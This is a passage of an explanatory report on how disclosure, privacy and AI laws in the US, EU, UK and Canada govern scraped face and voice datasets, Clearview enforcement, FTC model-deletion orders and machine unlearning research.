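California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, how the data serves the system's purpose, when they collected it and whether it contains personal information. The disclosure about personal information is the most useful for biometrics, though almost any web dataset contains some.

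A model that only recognises faces, voices or emotions is neither general-purpose nor generative, so neither duty covers it.

### A chain from face photos to a product

Suppose a company sells call-centre software that estimates whether a caller is angry, using a voice model trained on EmoVoxCeleb. For a customer to learn where the software came from, the record at each step would need to contain the following.

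| Step | What it contributed to the next step | What the record would need to contain |
|---|---|---|
| VGG Face | A list of 2,622 names and a face model | The photos came from image searches, for research on face recognition, apparently without consent |
| VoxCeleb | Speech clips labelled with names | The names came from VGG Face, and a model trained on its photos helped to assign them to YouTube videos |
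| EmoVoxCeleb | Estimated emotions for those clips | The clips came from VoxCeleb, and a face model trained on VGGFace2 and FERPlus guessed the emotions |
| Product | Scores for callers | All of the above, plus any data the company added |

The academic part of this history is public because each team described its method in a paper, but the papers do not come with the data. Someone who has VoxCeleb's licence and sound files but not its paper has no record of the connection to VGG Face. Standard forms such as datasheets for datasets could preserve this information if everyone who made a derivative passed them on.

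Even a complete log of copied files would not show the first link, between VGG Face and VoxCeleb, because VoxCeleb contains no VGG Face photos. A family tree like those on Hugging Face would not show it either, since nobody adapted the face model into a voice model. The EU template has the same gap. Its section on synthetic data excludes using AI to enrich a dataset, for example by writing descriptions of images, and adding emotion labels with a face model seems to fit that exclusion.

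Neither disclosure law requires the company to name EmoVoxCeleb, and a customer who sees only a score for each call cannot trace the product back to its training data.

An investigator with access to the voice model's embeddings could try a membership test on VoxCeleb's speakers. A positive result would suggest that the company had used their voices, but not whether it got them from VoxCeleb or from EmoVoxCeleb, which uses the same recordings. Membership tests on the voice model would not reveal the role of VGG Face, because none of its photos went into that model.

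## Laws that govern the collection and reuse of the data

Disclosure laws don't cover most collections of faces and voices, but privacy laws can restrict collection itself, and some also restrict later uses. The strictest rules in privacy laws usually apply only to biometric data. Laws define that term differently, so one may cover a new use of a scraped recording while another does not.

### Which signals count as biometric

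Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers a closed list of identifiers, which does not include gait: fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face geometry. A private company must tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a signed release. People can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks these rules carelessly, or $5,000 if it breaks them recklessly or on purpose. The Act excludes photographs, but federal judges in Illinois have held that a face scan computed from a photograph still counts.

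California's Consumer Privacy Act defines biometric information broadly to include any physiological, biological or behavioural characteristic that someone uses, or intends to use, to establish identity. Its examples include face images and voice recordings from which software could extract a template, as well as "gait patterns or rhythms". The Act gives weaker protection than Illinois law because people can tell a company to limit its use of such data, but the company rarely has to ask first. The law exempts publicly available information, but not biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge.

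The GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. Vlačihová explains in *60 miliard tváří* that a photo is not biometric data in this sense until an algorithm extracts an embedding from it. The GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify someone unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

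The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines biometric data almost as the GDPR does but drops the requirement about unique identification, so the definition also covers data used by systems that only estimate something about a person.

| Law | Gait embeddings used to recognise people | Emotion estimated from a face, without identifying anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Not covered | Disputed |
| California | Covered | Not biometric, though often still personal information |
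| GDPR | Covered, under the strictest rules | Usually ordinary personal data |
| AI Act | Covered | Covered |

A company that turned city walking videos into a gait search engine would have to consider California's biometric rules but not Illinois's, because the Illinois list doesn't include gait. If it instead estimated the walkers' moods from their faces, Illinois's rules might apply and California's might not, because California's definition depends on identity while the Illinois list includes scans of face geometry. Courts disagree on whether such a scan must be able to identify someone. In 2024 a federal appeals court in California, applying the Illinois Act, ruled for Meta because it could not identify people without Facebook accounts from the numbers it had computed from their faces.

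Under the GDPR, an emotion score attached to an identifiable person is personal data, and stricter rules apply if it reveals something about health. The AI Act's limits on emotion recognition cover emotion estimated from faces, voices or gait, so they can apply to systems that never identify anyone. They do not cover mood estimated from a written transcript, because text is not biometric data.

### When a second purpose is compatible

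The GDPR's purpose limitation rule is aimed directly at reuse. An organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not later process it in a way that is incompatible with them. To decide whether a new use is allowed, it has to work through these steps:

1. Identify the purpose it stated when it collected the data. European regulators consider "future research" too vague without more detail.
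2. Check whether the people concerned have consented to the new purpose, or a law authorises it. Either one makes the compatibility test unnecessary.
3. Otherwise, weigh the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for people, and any safeguards.
4. If the new purpose is compatible, tell people about it before starting. Biometric identification also needs one of the ten exceptions.

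In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice applied the test to Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider that had copied customer data into a test database while fixing a fault. The court said there must be a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the original purpose and the later one. It accepted that correcting errors in a customer database could be linked in this way to serving those customers, but Digi still could not keep the copy for longer than the work required.

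The law is less favourable to the reuse of face archives. For example, a conference organiser might want to take the named portraits it collected for printing badges and use them to put names to voices in recordings of the talks, much as VoxCeleb did with celebrities, or to estimate how attendees felt.

| Factor | Naming voices | Estimating emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Link with printing badges | Weak | None |
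| What attendees would expect | Staff looking at a portrait, not software searching recordings for it | Nobody reading a mood into a portrait |
| Nature of the data | Face matching produces biometric data used for identification | Mood, and possibly health |
| Consequences | Others could later recognise the person's voice elsewhere | A wrong score could affect how someone treats the person |
| Possible safeguards | Numbers in place of names, though the voices could still be matched | Reporting only an average for the whole audience |

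Both uses would probably fail. The emotion project would have a better chance if it kept only the average, which would also be the more accurate measure. Neither project would be very difficult technically, so the rule depends on the organiser applying it honestly or on somebody finding out.

A company that scrapes photos has no earlier relationship with the people in them. The company becomes responsible for the data when it copies the photos, and it needs its own lawful basis for copying them. Regulators have compared Clearview's purpose with people's reasons for posting their pictures. France's regulator concluded in 2021 that people who put photos online do not reasonably expect a company to use them to build a face-recognition system for police. A scraper with a lawful first purpose would still have to test any new purpose, such as voice or emotion recognition, before adding it. So would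 anyone who downloaded the collection, because they become responsible for their own copy.

The GDPR treats further processing for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, provided the researchers use safeguards such as collecting no more data than they need and replacing names with codes. This research exception can cover privately funded work, so funding from a lender would not by itself rule out a speaker-recognition study. Researchers still need a lawful basis, and to identify people by their biometrics they also need one of the ten exceptions to the GDPR's ban on processing biometric data for that purpose. The research exception does not cover a company that turns the resulting dataset into a product.

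In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening these rules in its digital omnibus package. Under the proposal, research would count as a compatible use without the five-factor test, and research that also served a commercial interest could qualify. That would make it easier to reuse a face archive in a voice or emotion project that could be described as research.

### The EU ban on scraping faces

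The AI Act makes it illegal in the EU to sell or use AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security-camera footage, or to put such systems into service for that purpose. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

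The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices state that the EU AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping for facial recognition databases covers only facial images, not voice samples or other biometric data. The ban also does not apply if no AI system takes part in the scraping, or if the faces are collected to train or test models that don't identify people or to train generators of imaginary people. A company could therefore scrape millions of voices for a speaker-recognition system without breaching the ban, though the GDPR would still apply.

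Under the guidelines, "untargeted" also excludes searches for a specific person or a group defined in advance, such as the victims of a crime. VoxCeleb's pipeline, which started with 2,622 names, seems targeted by that definition. WebBody4M, which started with 3.8 million names, is much harder to describe as targeted. VoxBlink2 is also a difficult case, because it matched the faces of YouTube users whom nobody had picked out in advance, but it produced a collection of voices. All three datasets predate the ban.

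The AI Act's ban covers creating or expanding a database, so searching an old one that no longer grows would be illegal only under some other rule. The ban also does little about a company that scrapes Europeans' photos in the United States and serves only American police, since the Act applies to foreign providers when they sell their systems in the EU or their output is used there. The Commission's 2025 package of amendments to the Act proposed no change to the ban.

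### Orders against Clearview

Regulators have used older privacy laws against Clearview, and the results are the best available evidence of whether such laws can control scraped data.

| Regulator | Year | Fine | Main order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 2021 | None | Delete one complainant's biometric profile |
| Australia | 2021 | None | Stop collecting Australians' images and delete those it held |
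| British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec | 2021 | None | Stop collecting residents' images and delete those it held |
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Stop processing and delete |
| UK | 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop processing and delete |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | Stop processing and delete |
| France | 2021–2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying | Stop processing and delete |
| Austria | 2023 | None | Delete one complainant's data |
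| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | End the violations or pay up to €5.1 million more |

Vlačihová puts the total European penalties against Clearview at €107 million, though the figure depends on the exchange rate and on which late penalties one counts. Clearview does not appear to have paid any of it. The company has no office in the EU and has not appointed the EU representative that the GDPR requires of foreign companies it covers, so regulators struggle even to deliver their decisions. Greece tried to serve its order on the company and failed. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers.

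There is no public evidence of mass deletion either. An Australian tribunal upheld part of the country's case against Clearview in 2023, and in August 2024 the privacy commissioner said that further action was not warranted. Meanwhile, Clearview's database kept growing. The orders have coincided with Clearview's withdrawal from some markets. It stopped offering its service in Canada in July 2020, during a joint investigation by four privacy commissioners, but kept collecting images of Canadians' faces.

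### Whether face search is monitoring

Because Clearview has no UK office or customers, UK law applies to it only if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the country. The ICO, the UK regulator, argued in *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) that the company monitors people's behaviour as well as identifying them.

In October 2023, the UK's First-tier Tribunal accepted that Clearview's processing was connected with monitoring, but ruled in the company's favor because it worked only for foreign governments, which put the processing outside data-protection law. When the regulator appealed, Clearview's general counsel, Jack Mulcaire, called the appeal "meritless", according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*.

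The Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it held that the exclusion for activities outside EU law does not protect private companies, even when their clients are foreign states. The tribunal also read "monitoring" broadly. According to A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal*, the term can include passively collecting, sorting, classifying and storing data with a view to profiling someone later, even if nobody is actively watching.

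Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it on 19–21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) relies on an account by an opponent of Clearview, the charity Privacy International, because Clearview's written argument was not made public. By that account, Clearview would lose the appeal if the judges found that it monitors behaviour itself. Otherwise, they would decide whether its processing "relates to" the monitoring that its police clients carry out with the results. Clearview argues that even if it does, the law does not apply because those clients are foreign states. Privacy International replied that only governments can claim that kind of protection, and noted that Clearview does not claim state immunity for its own activities.

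An officer can use the photos from a Clearview search to work out where someone has been and with whom, since the photos may come from many years and places. Clearview has to collect and store them all in advance for this to work. Its denial that it monitors anyone has some force if one considers a single search, because nobody has followed the person around, but less if one also considers the collection that the search depends on.

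Under a broad reading of "monitoring" that includes storing faces for possible later profiling, a foreign company could come under UK law before it adds emotion or gait data to its collection. It is less clear whether the law would also cover a foreign university that uses the same pictures only to measure a model's accuracy. Under a narrow reading that depended on a company's clients, Clearview could, oddly, stay outside UK law by selling only to foreign governments, while a sale to a bank might bring it back under that law.

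Even if the regulator wins in the Court of Appeal, the fine will remain unsettled, because the Upper Tribunal sent Clearview's challenge to the substance of the decision back to a new First-tier Tribunal. Clearview has warned that a deletion order could end its business, which is most plausible if it cannot separate UK faces from the rest.

### Clearview's defences in Canada

Provincial law in Canada can apply to an outside company with a "real and substantial connection" to the province, so Canadian courts did not have to decide what monitoring means. Clearview argued that it had no such connection to British Columbia after it left the Canadian market. It also argued that if the province's law still applied to it, collecting a single photo of one British Columbian from a server anywhere would be enough to bring a company under that law.

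In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, decided in February 2026, the Court of Appeal for British Columbia rejected Clearview's argument that the province's privacy law did not apply to it. The judges considered access to British Columbia essential to Clearview's business rather than incidental, because the business needs faces from everywhere and the company had said it could not keep its crawler out of the province. They added that, under Clearview's argument, any company that gathered personal information with a global search engine would be immune from domestic privacy law.

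Clearview's claim that it could not comply also looked weak because, to deal with litigation in Illinois, it had agreed to take steps to stop acquiring the faces of Illinois residents and to block searches of those it already had. It told British Columbia's commissioner that it could not do something similar there, but did not say why. The province's order requires only "best efforts", and it covers images and face embeddings but not the algorithm trained on them.

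The company also argued that the photos were public. British Columbia lets organisations use personal information without consent if it appears in a publication such as a magazine, book or newspaper. The court accepted the commissioner's view that social media is different, because its users create most of the content and keep some control over it. Other exceptions in the same regulation support this view. For example, a phone directory counts as public only if subscribers can refuse to be listed. European regulators similarly argue that someone who publishes a photo has not also published the embedding that software can extract from it.

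In Canada, even public information may be used only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The Canadian commissioners found Clearview's purpose unrelated to people's social reasons for posting their photos. They also noted that the company took pictures from websites without permission, that its service could harm the people it identified, and that most people in the database would never be implicated in a crime. They considered the data especially sensitive because faces change little over time and the collection included images of children.

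Clearview replied that its purpose could be legitimate even if it differed from that of the person who posted the photo, and that any harm came from the police rather than from Clearview. Police do make the arrests, but they can search billions of strangers only because Clearview collected their photos. The company's best argument is the benefit to investigations. Ton-That told The Washington Post, "Every photo in the data set is a potential clue", one that might save a life or clear an innocent person. Clearview says it has helped identify wanted criminals, including alleged rioters at the US Capitol in 2021. Such cases show that the database can be useful, but not that it has to include everyone. Police could run the same kind of search on a smaller collection, such as mugshots, though they would miss people with no record.

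Free expression has been Clearview's most successful argument. In 2025 an Alberta judge accepted that its scraping and its database were expressive activity protected by Canada's constitution. Blakes' *Alberta court expands scope of the publicly available exception to consent requirement* explains that he found that requiring consent while defining "publicly available" narrowly unjustifiably limited this freedom. Such a strict rule could also cover ordinary search engines, which copy web pages without asking the people named in them. Clearview still lost because the judge held that mass surveillance by face recognition was not a purpose a reasonable person would consider appropriate, according to Canadian Lawyer.

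Alberta's Court of Appeal ruled on 4 December 2026 that Clearview AI breached privacy law, upholding the earlier result. Mach (2026), in *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*, reports that the Court of Quebec also ruled against Clearview in 2026. The company has asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the British Columbia case.

If other courts followed the Alberta judge in protecting the copying of public photos as expression while still reviewing its purpose, regulators would have to show what was wrong with each use of a scraped collection. A face archive built for search would face a new review if it were later extended to emotion recognition, while a developer who copied the same photos to train an object detector might face no objection.

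### The American settlements

Clearview has also relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. In 2021 an Illinois state judge accepted that the amendment gave Clearview's collection of faces some protection, but allowed a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union to proceed because the state's consent rule served an important interest and did not aim to suppress speech.

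The two sides settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed not to give most private companies in the United States access to its face database. It also agreed not to work for Illinois government agencies, including police, for five years, and it offered Illinois residents a way to block their faces from search results. The agreement covered the database but not the face algorithm behind Clearview Consent.

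A separate class action brought together people across the country whose faces were in the database. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so the lawyers negotiated a 23% stake in the company instead. On the January 2024 valuation of $225 million, that was worth

0.23 × $225 million ≈ $51.8 million

In March 2025, a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave class members a stake in Clearview. About 39% of the stake's value was to go to the lawyers, leaving roughly $31.5 million for the class. At Illinois's minimum of $1,000 a person, even the whole stake would have covered fewer than 52,000 people. Class members get money only if Clearview is sold, lists its shares or has another event that turns the stake into cash, or if a court-appointed official chooses to take 17% of its revenue over a fixed period instead.

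The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the settlement, partly because it did not restrict what Clearview could do with the faces in its database. The settlement also gave the people in the database a financial interest in the company's success.

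## Laws that govern models and their uses

British Columbia's order against Clearview covers images and face embeddings but not the algorithm the company trained on them. American regulators have sometimes gone further by ordering companies to destroy models built on unlawfully obtained data, a remedy called model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, issued such an order in a face-recognition case in 2021.

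### Orders to delete models

Everalbum, a California company, ran a photo-storage app called Ever. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped users' photos by the faces in them. According to the FTC, Everalbum turned on face recognition by default, and from July 2018 it told users that it would use the feature only if they turned it on. Until April 2019, only users in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the EU had that choice.

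Everalbum also combined millions of faces from users' photos with faces from public datasets to make four training datasets. It used technology developed from one of them in the app's grouping feature and in the face recognition it sold to businesses. Those customers never received any photos, so a rule against sharing photos would not have stopped this reuse.

The FTC made its order final in May 2021. Everalbum had to delete three things:

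- within 30 days, the photos and videos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts
- within 90 days, face embeddings of users who had not expressly consented to them
- within 90 days, the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos

The last item covered models developed "in whole or in part" from those photos, according to Singer and Goodyear's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*, so mixing in public data did not exempt a model. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", as quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*. He contrasted the case with earlier ones in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion but both kept their algorithms, according to the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication.

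By then, Everalbum had closed the app, and it later renamed itself Paravision. In a 2022 compliance report, Paravision said it had sent the FTC the required sworn statements confirming each deletion. These statements seem to be the only public evidence that it complied. The order probably did the company little harm, because it had released a new model trained without Ever users' data in September 2020, eight months before the order became final, according to Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous*.

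Paravision reported that it trained its products only on public datasets, pictures of employees who had agreed in writing, and pictures bought from foreign suppliers who had to obtain consent. Most of the large public face datasets of the time were scraped without consent. The order protected Ever's customers, but may therefore have left the company relying more on photos of people who had not consented.

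The deletion clause also did not mention copies of the software that business customers might already have had. The FTC dealt with this problem more directly in December 2023, when it acted against Rite Aid, a drugstore chain whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the photos and any algorithms developed from them, tell third parties to do the same, and stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

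In the clearest recent case of photos moving from one service to a biometric system, OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos, with location and demographic data, to Clarifai in 2014. Clarifai is an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this, and the FTC alleged that OkCupid placed no contractual limits on how Clarifai could use the data. Clarifai trained face-recognition models on the photos. Its products can identify people and estimate their age, race and gender, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026).

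The FTC's March 2026 settlement with OkCupid and its affiliate Match prohibits them from misrepresenting their data practices but imposes no fine and does not require deletion. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, told the agency and a member of Congress in April that it had deleted the OkCupid photos and the models trained on them. It had received the photos about 12 years earlier and did not say how long it had used the models. Nobody outside the company seems to know whether any customer still has a model derived from them.

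Such orders may become rarer in the United States. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that FTC commissioner Mark Meador said on the day of the settlement that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures". They add that the agency commonly used deletion in privacy settlements under its previous chair, Lina Khan, including those with General Motors, Weight Watchers and Amazon.

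The FTC's approach also works better against broken promises than against scraping. Everalbum and OkCupid had both misled their own users. A company that copies strangers' photos from the web has usually made those people no promises, so the FTC would have to argue that the copying was unfair rather than deceptive, which is likely to be harder.

### When a model counts as personal data

European regulators can also order a company to erase a model, but the GDPR's rules for using a model depend on whether it contains personal data. The main guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection regulators, wrote it at the Irish regulator's request.

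A model designed to give out information about people in its training data is never anonymous. The EDPB gives the example of a voice generator adapted to mimic one person. Any other model is anonymous only if the risk of someone extracting training subjects' personal data from it is insignificant, and so is the risk of queries producing such data, even by accident. The regulator has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, and should not accept a developer's claim of anonymity without checking it.

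A company can reasonably argue that its face-recognition model is anonymous, since the model turns photos into embeddings and holds no list of the people it learned from. But the EDPB mentions membership inference, which means working out whether someone's data was used in training, as something people may be able to do with a model. Öztürk and Marcel's membership inference tests worked much better on models trained on fewer people. A company with a small training set might therefore find it harder to argue that its model is anonymous than a company that had scraped photos of far more people. The EDPB did not set a figure for how accurate a test must be before the risk stops being insignificant.

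The opinion also explains what happens if the training was unlawful. For example, a company might unlawfully train a model on interview recordings to estimate whether callers are angry, and a phone company might then want to use the model.

| Situation | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data, and the developer uses it | An order to delete that data would stop the developer from using it. Otherwise, regulators decide case by case how far the breach affects later use. |
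| The model contains personal data, and the phone company uses it | The phone company must check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. Riskier uses require a more thorough check. |
| The model is anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to the model itself, so the earlier breach should not affect its use. Processing callers' voices still needs its own lawful basis. |

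In all three situations, a regulator can still penalise the developer for the training. It can impose a fine, temporarily limit processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is impossible, it can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. Any order must be proportionate, and the regulator can consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

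The GDPR's treatment of models differs from the Everalbum order, which did not depend on whether anyone could recover a user's data from the models. The FTC wanted to stop the company from profiting from its deception, while the GDPR protects identifiable people. Under the GDPR, a company that used a model trained on unlawfully scraped faces could keep benefiting from it if the model was truly anonymous, unless a regulator sanctioned the training itself.

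The opinion says that purpose compatibility, the GDPR's test for reusing data, may be relevant to AI models, but does not analyse it. *AI model developers to see EU privacy watchdogs’ guidelines* (Newman, 2026) reports that the EDPB planned to publish guidelines by the end of 2026 on further use of data by AI models.

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice clarified when data counts as personal, in a case about an EU agency that handles failing banks. The agency had given coded comments from shareholders to the accounting firm Deloitte without telling the shareholders. The court held that coded data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it, because a recipient may have no reasonable way to identify anyone. But the agency's duty to inform people depended on whether it could identify them itself, not on whether Deloitte could. *When data relate to us*, from the digital-rights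 group EDRi, argues that the ruling confirms earlier case law and that removing names is not enough.

By the same logic, a model could be personal data for a developer that kept the training photos but not for a customer who had no way to link it to anyone. The customer would have a weaker argument that the model was not personal data if it had photos of the same people from another source and access to the model's embeddings, because a membership test needs both.

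Regulators have had little success in court cases about AI training. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's regulator had imposed on OpenAI, partly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes it as the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch of generative AI. The court did not rule on whether the training was lawful. According to *Establish, Then Escape?*, it found that the Italian regulator lost its authority once OpenAI had a recognised office in Ireland, even though the breaches came earlier. The same reasoning could help any foreign scraper that opens an EU office before regulators finish their cases.

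Regulators have achieved more through negotiation. In 2024 Ireland's regulator took X to court and got it to stop training its Grok chatbot on EU users' public posts. It also got Meta to pause similar plans for nearly a year. Neither case was about biometrics, and there seems to be no published example of an EU regulator ordering a company to erase a face or voice model.

### Limits on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

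The EU's AI Act regulates some uses of biometric systems regardless of the data they were trained on. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets the exception narrowly in its guidelines, so an employer could not use such a system to monitor staff for stress, though a hospital could use one for therapy. Pain and tiredness count as physical states rather than emotions, so a system can still check whether a driver is falling asleep.

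A second ban covers systems that sort people by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. This rules out commercial versions of the classifiers that Kosinski and Wang studied, although the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. The ban also does not apply to labelling or filtering a lawfully acquired biometric dataset, or to some sorting by police, for example by hair colour. Whether a use is legal can therefore depend on how the dataset was acquired. For example, someone who sorted unlawfully scraped faces by race to measure bias might not qualify for the labelling exception.

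| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Estimating a call-centre worker's mood from their voice | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Estimating a customer's mood on the same call | Allowed, but high-risk |
| Inferring someone's politics from a profile photo | Banned, except in scientific research |
| Estimating age or sex from a photo | Allowed, but probably high-risk if it sorts individuals by these traits |
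| Labelling a lawfully acquired face dataset by race to check for bias | Allowed |

"High-risk" is the Act's term for uses that are legal but strictly regulated. Developers must document these systems, manage their risks and design them so that humans can oversee them. They must also examine where their training data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. Few other legal requirements would make a developer look into a dataset's history.

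The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists emotion recognition among the uses whose duties now begin on 2 December 2027. Most systems already on sale by then will be exempt unless their developers change the design significantly. The duty to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation has applied since 2 August 2026.

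General-purpose models complicate these rules because a chatbot that can describe a picture can usually also guess the mood of the person in it. According to Paul, Weiss, draft Commission guidance provides that companies offering such models should consistently exclude high-risk uses in their documentation, marketing and contracts, or face the high-risk duties. A contract term will not stop someone who has downloaded the model, but that person would still break the law by using it to guess employees' moods.

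There has been little visible enforcement so far. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, completed its first inspections for banned AI practices in September 2026, which covered telemarketing among other industries (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). No fine under the emotion or categorisation bans seems to have become public.

The GDPR can restrict uses that the AI Act allows. In 2022 Hungary's regulator fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, about €650,000 at the time, for running software over recorded customer calls to estimate how the callers felt. The bank used the results to decide whom to call back. It had a legitimate reason to record the calls, but the regulator found that it had not properly informed customers about the analysis or weighed their interests.

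### What deleting one person's photos changes

Some of these laws let people ask a company to delete their data. Someone whose photos helped train a face model might hope that deletion would make the model worse at recognising them. Dulhanty and Wong (2020), in *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, measured how much being in the training data affects how well a model recognises a person.

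They tested an ArcFace model trained on 5.2 million photos of 93,431 people, from a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. From VGGFace2, they chose 1,000 people whose names also appeared in the training data and 1,000 whose names did not, half of them men and half women, with 50 photos each. They then hid one photo of a person among more than a million photos of strangers, and used each of that person's other 49 photos to search for it. Repeating this with every photo gave

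1,000 × 50 × 49 = 2,450,000

searches for each group. The table shows how often the hidden photo came first in the results.

| | In the training data | Not in the training data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 79.71% | 75.73% | 4.0 points |
| Men | 78.50% | 77.30% | 1.2 points |
| Women | 80.93% | 74.17% | 6.8 points |

If the difference came entirely from training, deleting one person's photos and retraining the model would reduce successful searches for that person from about 80 in 100 to 76. Each person is only about one in 93,000 people in the training data, and everyone else's photos provide most of the training the model needs to compare two pictures of a stranger.

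The size of the difference is uncertain because Dulhanty and Wong compared two groups of people instead of training the model with and without the same people. Both datasets came from the web, so some test photos may also have been in the training data, which would exaggerate the effect. Matching people by name could have understated it if people whose names were spelled differently in the two lists ended up in the wrong group. The model is also six years old, and Öztürk and Marcel's 2026 results suggest that the effect shrinks as the number of people in the training data grows.

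For someone who does not want to be found, deleting their photos and embeddings from the database that users search matters much more than changing the model. Even a perfect model cannot return a picture that is not in the database.

### Machine unlearning

Retraining a large model after every deletion request would be expensive. Machine unlearning methods try to produce, at lower cost, the model that would have resulted without the deleted data.

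One approach limits how much of a model must be retrained to delete data. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, divided the training data into separate parts called shards, trained one model on each, and combined the models' answers. To delete an item, they retrained only the model for its shard. In their tests, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for shopping records and 2.45 times as fast for pictures of house numbers, but only 1.36 times as fast for ImageNet, a much harder task.

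The savings shrink when many requests arrive together. If there are S shards and K people ask for deletion, with each person's photos all in one randomly chosen shard, the expected number of shards to retrain is

S × [1 − (1 − 1/S)^K]

With 20 shards, one request means retraining the model for one shard, or 5% of the data. Fifty requests at once would affect about 18.5 shards, or 92%. Sharding also suits face recognition poorly because each model would learn from fewer people, and accuracy depends heavily on the number of people in the training data.

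Most other methods adjust the finished model, for example by briefly training it to do worse on the data to be forgotten while keeping its performance on everything else. In 2023, Google helped organise a competition that tested such methods on a model that estimated people's ages from face photos, and nearly 1,200 teams took part. The best entries beat earlier methods, but they approximated retraining and did not guarantee that every trace of the deleted photos was gone.

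Standard tests can overstate how well inexact unlearning methods remove the influence of deleted data from a model. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, Hayes and colleagues (2024) found that the usual membership tests missed information that a test tailored to each item could detect. Some methods protected certain deleted items while making others easier to detect, and privacy could get worse for people whose data stayed in the model. A regulator who relied on an average score could therefore approve a method that failed to protect the person who had complained.

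Unlearned information can also come back. *Does Your LLM Truly Unlearn?* (2024) tested language models that had been trained to forget certain texts without losing their general abilities. On average, the models still had 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Storing the models' numbers less precisely, a common way to run models on cheaper hardware, raised that figure to 83%. Results for face models might differ.

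These experiments predate 2025, and newer methods are more robust. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that training a new model to imitate an unlearned one transferred its behaviour but left most of the hidden knowledge behind. A version of this method was about as hard to reverse as retraining without the unwanted data and used 60% to 80% of the computing power. It would still be expensive for a large model and, like the earlier methods, was tested on language models.

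Proving that a company has made a model unlearn data is a separate problem. Thudi and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different datasets can produce the same model, so nobody can prove from the finished model alone that its developer never used, or has properly removed, a particular photo. An auditor would have to check how the company trained the model. A sworn statement like Paravision's does not make that possible unless the company also keeps records that an outsider can inspect.

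Even perfect unlearning of one person's photos would hardly change the model's ability to recognise everyone else.

### Purpose limitation for models

The GDPR largely stops applying to models that are anonymous, and the AI Act restricts only the uses it lists. In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose extending the GDPR's purpose limitation rule from data to trained models. Developers would have to specify a model's purpose, and others could not reuse the model for an incompatible purpose, even if it contained no personal data.

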